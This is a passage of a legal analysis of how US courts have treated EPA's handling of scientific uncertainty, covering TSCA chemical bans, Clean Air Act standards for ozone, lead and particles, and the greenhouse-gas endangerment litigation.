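A more sympathetic court might have struck down only the weakest bans and kept the others. By EPA's figures, the ban on asbestos pipe accounted for about 28% of the rule's cost but only about 2% of the lives saved. The "unreasonable risk" wording probably made some kind of defeat likely, but the defeat was nearly total because of how the judges ruled.

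EPA never reissued the ban under the old Act. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered TSCA a dead letter, because EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under it after the decision. This was partly EPA's choice, since OSHA had lost the Benzene case, then returned with better evidence and won. But OSHA had needed a risk estimate for one substance, while EPA would have needed estimates for every milder remedy for every product. For 25 products and five remedies, EPA would have had to make 125 comparisons, before any work on substitutes.

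### What Congress changed in 2016

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which Obama signed in June 2016, rewrote section 6.

| Issue | 1976 Act | After 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding needed to act | A "reasonable basis to conclude" that a chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk | EPA "determines", after a formal evaluation, that the chemical "presents" one |
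| Cost in judging the risk | EPA weighs it | EPA must ignore it |
| Vulnerable groups | The section names none | EPA must consider groups at greater risk, such as infants, pregnant women and workers |
| Strictness of the remedy | Adequate protection by the "least burdensome" means | Enough that the chemical "no longer presents" the risk |
| Alternatives to compare | Every milder remedy, according to the Fifth Circuit | "1 or more" main alternatives |
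| Timetable | None for reviewing existing chemicals | Three years to evaluate, then two to issue a final rule, with limited extensions |
| Court review | Substantial evidence | Substantial evidence |

The new arrangement resembles the two steps Judge Bork set out for vinyl chloride, with EPA considering cost only at the second. The changes to the remedy clause also addressed Smith's main objection, because EPA no longer has to analyse every measure less strict than a ban.

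The finding itself became slightly less precautionary. Congress dropped "reasonable basis to conclude" and "will present" and added a requirement to use the "best available science". It also kept the substantial-evidence test, although Smith had relied on it throughout his opinion.

### The solvent ruling of 2026

Methylene chloride is a solvent used in paint strippers and degreasers. In 2020, during President Trump's first term, EPA evaluated 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). Under President Biden, EPA replaced those separate findings with a single finding for the chemical as a whole. Its 2024 rule banned 40 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls.

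In East Fork Enterprises v. EPA, the Fifth Circuit set aside both the rule and the finding on 15 September 2026. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court required EPA to judge each use separately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups had filed a brief opposing the whole-chemical approach.

The text allows both readings. EPA must decide whether "a chemical substance" presents an unreasonable risk "under the conditions of use". The first phrase suggests one answer for each chemical, while the second suggests looking at particular uses. The choice matters when exposures add up. Suppose a mechanic breathes the solvent while degreasing parts at work and while stripping paint at home, and each activity brings 60% of the exposure that EPA considers unreasonable. Neither use alone reaches that level, but together they reach 120% of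 it. In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit let EPA add up lead from different sources for this reason. EPA could still do something similar under the Fifth Circuit's approach by counting a person's other exposures when it judges each use.

The court also rejected EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, finding that it lacked substantial evidence and conflicted with OSHA's standards. EPA had reason to be cautious, since some workers fall outside OSHA's rules and some employers break them. But that would justify assuming only that some workers go unprotected.

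EPA had set an eight-hour limit of 2 parts per million, compared with OSHA's 25, and the court questioned whether EPA had shown that the lower limit was necessary. OSHA's limit is a poor guide to what is necessary, because OSHA cannot set a limit lower than industry can feasibly meet, whereas EPA must remove the unreasonable risk. The court relied on the words "to the extent necessary", which Congress had kept from the 1976 Act. EPA could read those words as setting a minimum level of protection, but the court read them as setting a maximum too, which restored some of the force of "least burdensome".

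*The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) concludes that EPA needs a strong record and cannot dismiss contrary information without a robust justification. The case is imperfect evidence of how the 2016 wording would fare with a fully committed agency, because EPA told the court in May 2025 that it would not defend two positions from its own brief (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025).

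Other solvent rules are also in doubt. The Fifth Circuit paused a challenge to the rule on perchloroethylene, a degreaser, so that EPA could revise it. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer* (2026) reported that the agency expected to finish in 2027. A group of states argued in August 2026, in a case about trichloroethylene, that EPA may judge a chemical as a whole. A decision in their favour would put two appeals courts in conflict.

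### Asbestos returns to the same court

EPA tried again to ban asbestos in March 2024. Its rule covered the remaining known uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos still known to enter the country. Chemical companies that used chrysotile to make chlorine thought the rule went too far. The steelworkers' union wanted more protection for workers during the phase-out, and health groups wanted EPA to cover other types and uses of asbestos.

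*Asbestos Ban Under Fire* (2025) noted that some industry briefs still cited the "least burdensome" test from 1991, although Congress had deleted those words in 2016. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (ADAO), a campaign group, was one of the challengers. ADAO (2026) quoted a government lawyer, Laura Glickman, who told the judges it was unclear when EPA could ever ban a chemical if it could not ban asbestos.

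On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* without answering that question. It held that no challenger had properly shown standing, meaning an injury from the rule that a court could remedy. The industry groups' opening brief had addressed standing in one sentence and a citation, and had identified no injured member. The judges had raised the problem themselves a few days before the hearing.

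The ban therefore remains in force, and Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. It survived because of how the challengers argued their case, so its survival is no evidence that the 2016 wording would protect a ban on the merits. The court expressly declined to discuss what its solvent ruling would mean for later cases.

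### Suits to make EPA do more

The amended Act has also given environmental groups some leverage, especially where Congress removed the need to find an unreasonable risk. For certain toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, the 2016 law requires EPA to reduce exposure "to the extent practicable" without first completing a risk evaluation. EPA restricted decaBDE, a flame retardant, under this provision but left it unregulated in recycled plastic, waste, wastewater and sewage sludge. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit left the restrictions in place and ordered EPA to tighten them or better justify the gaps (Borst, 2026, *Court orders EPA to redo Biden-era flame retardant rule*).

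Groups that had to prove an unreasonable risk themselves had more difficulty. TSCA lets citizens petition EPA for a rule and sue if it refuses. Opponents of adding fluoride to drinking water did so and persuaded a trial judge in California that the practice posed an unreasonable risk. The Ninth Circuit threw out the resulting order, also in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Order to Regulate Fluoride in Water Overturned on Appeal* (2026) reports that the appeals court faulted the judge for "commandeering the case" by taking over the presentation of evidence. The court did not decide whether fluoride at the usual level is dangerous.

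## 1997 to 2019: constitutional challenge and later tests of the air quality standards

In the late 1990s, business groups argued that the Clean Air Act itself gave EPA too much power, whereas companies in the chemical cases had complained about how EPA used its power. The business groups relied on the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its choices. In their view, the Act's phrase "an adequate margin of safety" did not supply one.

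The dispute began in July 1997, when EPA revised two standards. For ozone, it replaced a one-hour limit of 0.12 ppm with an eight-hour limit of 0.08 ppm, because new studies had linked long exposures at low levels to coughing, painful breathing and reduced lung function. It also set the first separate limits for fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometres across), at 15 µg/m³ for the annual average and 65 µg/m³ for the daily average. (EPA cut the annual limit to 9 in 2024.) EPA regarded ozone as a non-threshold pollutant and thought fine particles might be one too, so it again had to set limits above zero without knowing of any harmless level.

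### "How much is too much"

In May 1999 a D.C. Circuit panel sided with the business groups by two votes to one in *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. Judge Williams, who had enforced the ban on cancer-causing dyes in 1987, wrote this part of the opinion. He accepted that it was sensible for EPA to consider how severe an effect was, how certain it was and how many people it affected. But he found nothing in the Act or in EPA's reasoning to show how strict the standards should be. He wrote that it was as though Congress had ordered EPA to pick "big guys" and EPA had promised to consider height and weight without giving a cut-off.

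EPA said it chose an ozone limit of 0.08 ppm over 0.07 partly because serious effects were less certain at lower levels. Williams replied that this is true of every reduction, so the same reason could have justified stopping at the pollution levels of the London smog of 1952, which probably killed about 4,000 people in a week. EPA's reason for tightening a limit, that harm was possible at the existing level, could equally have justified a limit of zero. EPA had also noted that 0.07 was close to the highest natural levels of ozone. Williams pointed out that 0.08 was closer to those levels than 0.09, so the same argument could have justified choosing 0.09.

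Judge Tatel (1999), dissenting in the same case, thought EPA had a real basis for its limits. Natural ozone peaks ranged from 0.042 to 0.075 ppm, so natural ozone alone could exceed a limit of 0.07 ppm but not one of 0.08 ppm. For fine particles, the studies with statistically significant results had average concentrations of about 16 to 21 µg/m³, and EPA had set its limit just below that range. The Supreme Court had also upheld vaguer instructions to agencies, such as to license broadcasters in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates. Tatel argued that if EPA had misread the studies, a court could correct the error through ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review.

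Tatel showed that EPA's choices were less arbitrary than Williams suggested. But by relying mainly on statistically significant results, EPA was deciding how much doubt to tolerate, and Congress had not made that decision. The judges' underlying disagreement was about whether Congress had to make it.

The panel sent the standards back so that EPA could find a principle to limit its own discretion, but it did not strike down the Act. It suggested that EPA use a common unit of harm combining the number of people affected with the severity and probability of the effects. EPA could not choose to stop where further cuts would cost too much, because the panel also confirmed that cost was irrelevant.

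EPA asked for a rehearing, arguing that the Supreme Court had never required criteria so exact that they left an agency no choice between numbers. Its lawyers also offered the principle that a standard must be "neither more nor less stringent than necessary". In October 1999 the D.C. Circuit panel declined to decide whether that principle was sufficient, because EPA had not treated it as a limit when it set the standards.

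### Whitman and the meaning of "requisite"

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in Whitman v. American Trucking Associations in February 2001. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, first rejected the panel's remedy because the statute itself had to contain the principle guiding the agency's discretion. An agency that Congress has given too much power cannot cure the problem by promising to use only some of it, he reasoned, since deciding how much to use would itself exercise the forbidden power.

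The Act tells EPA to set standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. Scalia held that the word "requisite" limited EPA's discretion, because he read it as "sufficient, but not more than necessary". EPA's lawyers had offered almost the same reading in 1999.

Scalia had several reasons for thinking this wording definite enough. EPA had to act on a limited set of pollutants and base each standard on published criteria reflecting the latest science. The Court had also accepted similar wording before. FindLaw's *Clarence Thomas's Challenge to the Rehnquist Court's Vision of Representative Government* describes two of the provisions he used for comparison, the Attorney General's power to restrict a drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety" and the OSH Act's clause on toxic materials. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who had wanted to strike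 down the OSH Act clause in 1980, joined this part of the opinion. According to Oxford University Press' *Briefs in Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*, Scalia emphasised that the Court had struck down statutes on this ground only twice.

Scalia agreed that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power, and that standards affecting the whole economy require substantial guidance. But he denied that Congress must specify how much harm is too much. His definition of "requisite" does not specify this either, since an official who knows that a standard must be no stricter than necessary still has to decide how much protection is necessary. The definition does exclude certain reasons, so EPA may not choose a looser limit because an industry is struggling, or a stricter one because the industry can easily afford it.

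The industry groups also asked the Court to let EPA consider cost. They argued that the words "requisite" and "adequate" allowed this, and that a ruinously expensive standard could damage health by putting people out of work. Scalia rejected the argument. Like Wright in Lead Industries, he relied on Congress's express mentions of cost elsewhere in the Act. He added that Congress would not have authorized something so important through such modest words.

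Justice Breyer agreed about cost but wrote separately, partly to explain why the result need not ruin industry. In his view, a "requisite" standard does not have to eliminate every risk. EPA may consider how serious an effect is, how many people it affects and how much risk of that kind the public ordinarily tolerates. It may also consider whether a rule promotes "safety overall", since a rule that causes more illness than it prevents does not protect public health. The 1999 panel had already ruled that EPA had to consider the possible health benefits of ozone, which blocks some ultraviolet light, and the Supreme Court did not review that ruling.

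Breyer's approach gives EPA a lawful reason to set a standard above zero. But like Bork's test of acceptable risk in the vinyl chloride case, it lets some economic considerations back in indirectly, because what the public tolerates already depends partly on benefits and costs.

Justice Thomas joined Scalia's opinion but questioned the "intelligible principle" test it applied. He noted that the Constitution vests "all" the legislative powers it grants in Congress and does not mention intelligible principles. He thought some decisions might be too significant to delegate even under a clear principle. No party had asked the Court to reconsider its precedents, but he said he would be willing to do so in a future case. If a majority adopted his view, a statute that left a large enough decision to an agency might be unconstitutional even if it gave the agency clear guidance.

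### Upholding the standards on the evidence

The case then went back to the same three D.C. Circuit judges, who had not yet decided whether EPA's reasoning was adequate. In March 2002 they unanimously upheld both standards in *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, with Tatel writing the opinion.

The companies argued that EPA had to identify a safe level of each pollutant and measure the remaining risk. Tatel held that EPA must describe its reasoning but need not quantify the risk it considers acceptable. If it had to, it would have to leave a pollutant unregulated until it understood every danger, which would defeat the purpose of a margin of safety. He also rejected a demand that EPA obtain and publish the raw data behind the studies it used.

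On ozone, Tatel acknowledged that some of the companies' criticisms had merit. He was most persuaded by the lack of controlled experiments on people at concentrations below 0.08 ppm. EPA could reasonably stop at that level until someone ran such experiments.

He also gave weight to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a body of outside experts created by the Act. Its seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a representative of the states' air pollution agencies. EPA must summarise the committee's recommendations when it proposes a standard, and explain any important departure from them. Of the ten members of the committee's ozone panel who had given a view on the level, eight favoured 0.08 or higher, and the other two accepted EPA's range of 0.07 to 0.09 and called the choice a policy decision.

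Scientific uncertainty helped EPA defend a lenient limit as well as a strict one. Environmental groups objected that the daily limit for particles, 65 µg/m³, was too weak. EPA had originally proposed 50, and it allowed about seven days a year above the final limit. Tatel accepted EPA's explanation that it could not separate the effects of bad days from those of year-round pollution. Every city in which researchers had linked short-term exposure to illness also had an annual average above the new annual limit of 15.

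Tatel noticed that this explanation left open why EPA needed a daily limit at all, if it had no evidence that high-pollution days were dangerous in otherwise clean areas. No challenger had raised the question in those terms, and he pieced together an answer from EPA's statements about emergencies such as the London smog. This was generous to EPA, because an agency is supposed to explain for itself how its reasons fit together.

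### Lead again: how EPA reached 0.15

In 2008 EPA cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 µg/m³ to 0.15. Battery recyclers and Doe Run, a lead company, sued. In 2010 a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the new limit in *Coalition of Battery Recyclers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*, in an opinion by Judge Rogers.

In 1978 EPA had looked for a safe level of lead in children's blood. By 2008 it had concluded that science recognised no such level, so it had to decide how much harm to allow. It measured the harm in lost IQ points. The calculation needed three figures:

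- **The loss to allow.** EPA decided that lead from the air should not cost exposed children more than 2 IQ points on average. The advisory committee had called a loss of 1 to 2 points across a population "highly significant".
- **The effect of blood lead on IQ.** EPA took one group of children from each of four studies and used the median result, a loss of 1.75 points for each additional µg/dl.
- **The effect of air on blood.** EPA estimated that each 1 µg/m³ of lead in the air adds between 5 and 10 µg/dl to children's blood, and it chose 7.

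Each 1 µg/m³ of lead in the air would therefore lower IQ by 12.25 points (7 × 1.75). Dividing the allowed loss of 2 points by 12.25 gives about 0.16 µg/m³, close to EPA's limit of 0.15. At 0.15, the predicted average loss is about 1.8 points.

| | 1978 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep 99.5% of young children below 30 µg/dl | Prevent an average loss of more than 2 IQ points from lead in the air |
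| Blood lead that air may add, on average | 3 µg/dl | About 1.1 µg/dl (2 ÷ 1.75) |
| Blood lead added by each 1 µg/m³ in air | 2 µg/dl | 7 µg/dl |
| Limit | 1.5 µg/m³ | 0.15 µg/m³ |

The stricter view of harm accounts for less of the change in the limit than the new estimate of how much lead reaches the blood from the air. The stricter view cut the amount of lead that air could add to the blood by a factor of about 2.6, and the new estimate cut the limit by a further factor of 3.5.

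The result is still sensitive to EPA's choices. Allowing a loss of 1 point would have given a limit of about 0.08. An air-to-blood figure of 5 would have given 0.23, and a figure of 10 would have given 0.11. The committee had recommended 0.20 or less.

The companies argued that IQ tests have an error of three or four points, so nobody could detect a two-point loss in an individual child. Rogers answered that they had confused individuals with populations. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a two-point drop in the average raises the share of children scoring below 70 from about 2.3% to 3.1% and cuts the share above 130 from about 2.3% to 1.6%. Those changes are substantial in a large population.

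The recyclers also complained that EPA had left out three groups of children with higher blood lead levels. EPA had concluded that each extra microgram does more damage when a child has little lead to begin with. The average American child under six had only 1.8 µg/dl, and the groups EPA chose averaged between 2.9 and 3.8, closer to that figure than the groups it left out. The court found EPA's choice reasonable. It also allowed EPA to base the limit on children living near sources of lead rather than on the average child, because the Act protects sensitive groups.

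EPA could also be criticized as too lenient, since it allowed losses at the top of the range that the committee wanted to prevent. But Rogers noted that even if EPA had failed to explain this leniency, that could not help companies that thought the limit was too strict.

### Several defensible numbers

Industry drew a new argument from the definition of "requisite". If a standard must be neither stricter nor weaker than necessary, perhaps only one number can be right at any time. Mississippi and several industry groups argued this after EPA lowered the ozone limit from 0.08 to 0.075 ppm in 2008. They wanted EPA to show why the old limit, which had been "requisite" in 1997, no longer was.

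In *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit replied that this argument assumed more scientific certainty than exists. EPA sets standards through policy judgments about uncertain evidence, so more than one level can be defensible, and an earlier choice gets no special protection. The evidence had also changed. In 2002, the lack of experiments below 0.08 ppm had justified not setting the standard lower, but EPA now had two new studies of people exposed at and below that level.

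States and environmental groups wanted a stricter limit, as did EPA's science advisers, who had unanimously found "overwhelming scientific evidence" for a limit of no more than 0.070 parts per million (Lazarus 2013). Lisa Jackson, who became EPA's head in 2009, had also called the 2008 limit too weak, but in September 2011 EPA dropped its plan to reconsider the limit and ended up defending it in court.

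The court upheld 0.075 anyway, because the committee had not made clear how far its recommendation rested on science and how far on policy. If the committee had found as a scientific matter that 0.070 was likely to cause harm, EPA would have had to justify its doubts about that finding. But EPA, not the committee, decides how much uncertain risk to tolerate. FindLaw quotes the court as saying that "reasonable people might disagree" about the new studies. The distinction between science and policy is sound in principle but difficult for the committee, since a recommended number nearly always combines science with a judgment about how much caution is appropriate.

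EPA lowered the ozone limit again in 2015, to 0.070 parts per million, and the D.C. Circuit reviewed it in Murray Energy v. EPA (2019). By then, EPA's advisers were separating their scientific advice from their policy advice. They told EPA that the science supported a limit anywhere from 0.060 to 0.070, but their policy advice was to set it below 0.070 because that level might leave little margin of safety. EPA chose 0.070, and the court held that the agency could accept the scientific advice without following the policy advice.

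Industry argued in Murray Energy that some areas could never meet the limit because of ozone from natural sources and other countries. The court held that EPA did not have to loosen the standard for that reason. In 1981 it had rejected a similar argument from Houston, that natural conditions made the earlier ozone limit unattainable. Ozone harms people's health whatever its source. The Act deals with pollution from these sources later, when EPA decides whether an area has met the standard. EPA can exclude readings caused by exceptional events, such as wildfires, and the Act gives some relief to areas affected by foreign pollution.

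These rulings leave EPA some freedom to consider natural ozone levels. Judge Tatel's 2002 opinion allowed the agency to consider them when choosing between standards of 0.07 and 0.08 parts per million. Murray Energy rejected industry's argument that EPA had to consider them.

### Where challengers have won

Challengers have had little success arguing that the science is uncertain, because the margin of safety exists to deal with uncertainty. They have done better when EPA left a gap in its reasoning. The same 1999 decision that found the Act unconstitutional also rejected EPA's method of measuring coarse particles, those between 2.5 and 10 micrometres across. Industry did not have to dispute that coarse particles are harmful to win that point, because EPA had measured everything up to 10 micrometres, including the fine particles it was already limiting separately.

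Health groups had won in a similar way in American Lung Association v. EPA (1998). EPA had found that short bursts of sulphur dioxide caused breathing trouble in some people with asthma, but declined to limit them. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back because EPA had not explained why these repeated attacks were not a public health problem. EPA adopted a one-hour limit in 2010. In American Farm Bureau v. EPA (2009), the court also faulted EPA's explanation for a particle standard.

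The ozone cases also concerned the standards that protect plants and other aspects of public welfare. In 2008 EPA agreed with its advisers that total exposure over a growing season best predicted damage to plants, but it used the eight-hour health standard for plants too because the two approaches overlapped considerably. In *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013, Justia), the court sent this standard back because EPA had never determined what level of protection was "requisite" for public welfare, and so could not show that the health standard was strict enough to provide it.

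EPA made a different mistake in 2015. It averaged its target for seasonal exposure over three years, although its advisers had recommended looking at single years because an average can hide one very bad season. The court in Murray Energy sent the standard back, partly because EPA had not adequately explained why it departed from that advice. In December 2020 EPA kept the same limit of 0.070 for plants and explained it more fully, so environmental groups had won twice in court without getting a separate seasonal standard.

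## 2007 and after: whether uncertainty can excuse a refusal to regulate

A precaution mandate does not always force an unwilling agency to act. When health and environmental groups have sued EPA for doing nothing, the agency has often answered that it needs more evidence. The Supreme Court restricted that defence in a 2007 climate change case, but lower courts had already rejected weaker versions of it.

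### Lead and sulphur dioxide

The 1976 ruling that forced EPA to list lead as an air pollutant depended on the word "shall". The Clean Air Act said the Administrator "shall" list each pollutant that in his judgment harms health or welfare and that comes from numerous or diverse sources. The same sentence described these as pollutants for which he "plans to issue air quality criteria", the scientific documents that support a standard. EPA admitted that lead was harmful and came from many sources, but it preferred to control lead in petrol. It therefore said it had no plan to issue criteria and no duty to list lead.

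In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Train* (1976), Judge Smith rejected this argument for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. He reasoned that "shall" would have no effect if EPA could escape the duty by not planning to carry it out. He thought the words about plans applied only to the first list, due in January 1971, and he noted that the Senate committee had expected EPA to issue criteria for lead. The section on fuels, by contrast, allowed EPA to regulate but did not require it. In a footnote, Smith called it "irrelevant" that gaps in the science might make a standard hard to set, because the committee had told EPA to use the best information available.

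EPA lost largely because it had already conceded that lead was harmful. The ruling did not settle what would happen if an Administrator avoided judging whether a pollutant was harmful.

EPA came close to doing that with sulphur dioxide. Health groups wanted it to limit five-minute bursts of the gas, which can make it hard for people with asthma to breathe. They had to sue twice to get a decision, and in 1996 EPA refused. *American Lung Ass'n v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), the court opinion printed in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes what the agency knew. At 0.60 parts per million, at least a quarter of people with asthma who were breathing hard had reactions well outside their normal daily range. EPA estimated that 68,000 to 166,000 people with asthma encountered such bursts each year while breathing hard, for a total of 180,000 to 395,000 exposures. A quarter of the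 higher estimate is 41,500 people, though industry studies suggested that EPA had overestimated some exposures.

Experts disagreed about whether a single brief attack counted as harm. EPA left that question open but accepted that repeated attacks mattered for public health. It then declined to set a limit because the bursts were "localized, infrequent and site-specific".

Judge Tatel, writing for the D.C. Circuit, replied that all pollution is local in some sense. EPA might be entitled to decide that 41,500 people were too few to justify a national limit, but it had to state the standard it was applying. Tatel did not decide whether EPA may leave an identifiable group exposed to a known harm, though he observed that the agency's broad freedom to guard against unknown dangers does not necessarily allow it to ignore documented ones.

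### The profound uncertainty test

In 1999 a group of private organisations asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA refused in 2003, arguing that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over these gases and that, even if it had the power, regulating them would be unwise at that time. It cited uncertainty about the climate, the President's voluntary programmes and the inefficiency of dealing with vehicles alone. It also thought that acting alone could weaken American efforts to persuade developing countries to cut their emissions.

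Massachusetts and other states joined the challenge. In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against EPA. Justice Stevens, who had written the main opinion in the Benzene case, wrote the majority opinion. The Court held that Massachusetts could sue because rising seas were already taking its coastal land. It also held that greenhouse gases were "air pollutants" under the Act, and that courts may review an agency's refusal to make a rule, although they should be highly deferential. By contrast, courts usually cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce an existing rule against a particular offender.

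EPA's duty to set vehicle standards depends on the Administrator's "judgment", which EPA read to include whether regulating was wise. Stevens held that the word covered only whether the emissions contribute to a danger, and was not "a roving license to ignore the statutory text". EPA's views on diplomacy and voluntary programmes therefore could not justify its refusal to regulate.

Uncertainty was at least relevant to the question of danger, but Stevens allowed it as an excuse only if it was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment", in which case "EPA must say so". Preferring to wait because of "some residual uncertainty" was not enough.

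The test is whether the agency can form a view, however uncertain that view is. Suppose an agency puts the chance that a pollutant is harmful at 60% and expects five more years of research to move its estimate to somewhere between 30% and 90%. It can already decide whether 60% amounts to a reasonable anticipation of danger. The uncertainty would be profound if equally credible methods gave answers from almost 0% to almost 100% and the agency had no basis for preferring any of them.

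Under the majority's ruling, EPA could find that greenhouse gases were dangerous, find that they were not, or give a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide.

### Scalia's dissent

Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, objected that nothing in the Act required the Administrator to form a judgment whenever someone filed a petition. Congress had imposed such a duty in a law on job-training grants, which ordered the Secretary of Labor to decide complaints about misused money within 120 days. The vehicle section had no similar deadline. It specified what any judgment must be about, but not which reasons for delaying one were acceptable. Scalia thought EPA's reasons were ones that agencies regularly consider, and should consider, before entering a new field.

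Scalia also argued that EPA had met the majority's test. The agency had quoted at length from a 2001 report by the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. According to that report, a causal link between greenhouse gases and the warming of the twentieth century "cannot be unequivocally established". He wrote that he could not conceive of what else the Court wanted EPA to say.

Scalia was right that the section set no deadline for a judgment, but his reading would have made the duty to regulate largely optional. An Administrator who expected the evidence to show a danger could have delayed the finding for as long as some policy reason for delay existed. Scalia was willing to assume that such delays had a limit, but he did not say what it was.

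His argument about the science was weaker. The Council had called the evidence "suggestive" of a link but not proof of one, and the Act required only a reasonable anticipation of danger, which an agency may be able to find without unequivocal proof. The majority, however, never explained how to tell profound uncertainty from the residual kind, which makes its test hard to apply. It relied partly on the fact that EPA had not said it was unable to decide, only that regulating would not be "effective or appropriate" at that time. A later Administrator could try to meet the test by choosing words more carefully, though a court would still have to find the explanation reasonable.

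The majority also told EPA to ground its reasons "in the statute". *Mass v. EPA Reconsidered*, in Law & Liberty, complained of "calculated ambiguity" and asked whether EPA could refuse to find a danger because the finding would have absurd consequences elsewhere in the Act. On EPA's reading of the Act, regulating greenhouse gases from vehicles would also require permits for factories and other buildings that emitted them.

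### Acting on climate despite the doubts

In December 2009, EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. States and industry groups challenged the finding, arguing that it would have absurd consequences because hundreds of thousands of small sources could need permits. In Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA (2012), the D.C. Circuit held that this had no bearing on whether the gases were dangerous. It also refused to make EPA consider the benefits of activities that emit the gases, or how well society might adapt to a warmer climate.

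EPA had concluded that human emissions were "very likely" the main cause of recent warming. It relied on the basic physics of the atmosphere, estimates of past temperatures, and computer models that reproduced the warming only when they included human emissions. Some of this evidence was weaker than the rest. For example, EPA acknowledged significant uncertainty in comparing recent temperatures at particular places with earlier ones back to the year 900.

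Industry argued that the record was too uncertain to support a finding of danger. The court reasoned that if residual uncertainty could not excuse EPA's refusal to act in 2007, EPA must be able to act despite it. Texas wanted EPA to identify the concentration at which greenhouse gases become dangerous. The court called this another version of the argument about uncertainty and rejected it, citing *Ethyl* for the view that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm.

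The challengers also objected that EPA had relied on large scientific reviews, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, instead of judging the evidence for itself. The court found that EPA had examined how the reviews were prepared and used them as evidence. It wrote that an agency need not "re-prove the existence of the atom" every time it considers a scientific question. Critics had found two mistakes in the Panel's work, about how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level and how fast Himalayan glaciers are shrinking, but EPA had relied on neither.

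Health and environmental groups have challenged EPA's February 2026 rescission of the finding in the D.C. Circuit.

### Fine particles and farm dust

Between those two climate rulings, the D.C. Circuit considered claims in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009) that EPA had done too little about fine particles and too much about another kind. In 2006 EPA had cut its daily limit for fine particles from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre but kept the annual limit at 15, although its science advisers had recommended 13 to 14.

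EPA based the annual limit only on studies of long-term exposure and relied on the daily limit to prevent short-term effects. The court found that EPA had not justified this division. Studies of Phoenix, of Santa Clara County in California and of eight Canadian cities had found short-term effects where the annual average was below 15. Some cities also had fairly high pollution all year but few days above 35, so the new daily limit would do little for them.

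EPA had also set aside a study that linked fine particles to slower lung growth in Californian children, because no other study had measured growth over time. Yet a study of 24 cities had found weaker lungs in children, though it measured them only once. The court accepted that each study alone was "far from conclusive". But EPA's own scientists had considered the two together fairly strong evidence, and the court thought the agency had dismissed them too hastily.

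The court did let EPA rely on uncertainty in one respect. On one set of assumptions, a risk assessment predicted 3,700 premature deaths in nine cities under EPA's limits, and a stricter annual limit of 12 might have prevented about 80% of them. EPA declined to use these figures because the underlying studies could not show whether there was a level at which particles were harmless. The court deferred because EPA had examined the assessment and explained its doubts. It also left the annual limit of 15 in force while EPA reconsidered, since removing a weak standard would have left people less protected. EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012.

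Farm groups, by contrast, wanted EPA to stop regulating coarse particles in rural dust. They cited studies that had found no significant health effects from dust storms or from volcanic ash after Mount St. Helens erupted. EPA called the evidence "inconclusive" but kept the limit. It noted that people may stay indoors during dust storms and that ordinary rural dust can contain metals, moulds and other contaminants. The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA, finding that the groups had treated uncertainty about whether the dust was harmful as certainty that it was safe. The court also refused to apply the significant-risk requirement from the Benzene case to air quality standards.

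### When EPA could wait: acid rain

EPA has successfully defended a refusal to act by claiming that it could not form a judgment. In 2012 it found that its standards for nitrogen and sulphur oxides did not adequately protect lakes and streams from acid rain, but it put off setting a new standard until it had done more research. The Center for Biological Diversity and others sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the delay in an opinion by Judge Randolph (2014). According to Justia's *Center for Biological Diversity v. EPA* (2014), the court reasoned that the Act requires a reasoned judgment and that EPA had found it could not form one. The law firm Holland & Knight (2014) reported that the court also said a rule based on such uncertain science would itself be arbitrary.

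EPA knew that acid rain was doing damage but was uncertain about the solution and did not think it could choose a sound limit. That is hard to reconcile with Smith's view, in a footnote in the case about lead, that difficulty in setting a standard was irrelevant. The statute's wording explains part of the difference. EPA had to set a first standard for any pollutant it listed. For existing standards, it must complete a review every five years but make only such changes "as may be appropriate".

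The court's approach makes sense if the agency uses the time to find an answer. In this case, EPA did not finish revising the standards until 2024, and the sulphur limit it then chose was too weak to reduce pollution.

### Chlorpyrifos and the burden of uncertainty

Under the federal food law, uncertainty can instead be a reason to change existing limits. The law's 1996 safety standard for pesticides lets EPA leave a residue limit in effect only if it finds a reasonable certainty of no harm. In 2007 environmental groups asked EPA to revoke every limit for chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that farmers use on many food crops. They argued that the limits were unsafe, especially for infants and children, whom the law protects with an extra tenfold margin.

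EPA did not answer in time. The Ninth Circuit called the delay "egregious" and ordered a response, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021). According to Quimbee's *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Wheeler*, EPA proposed a ban in 2015 and found in a 2016 risk assessment that exposure exceeded what the law allowed, but in 2017, under a new administration, it denied the petition because it considered the science unresolved. It said it would look again in 2022.

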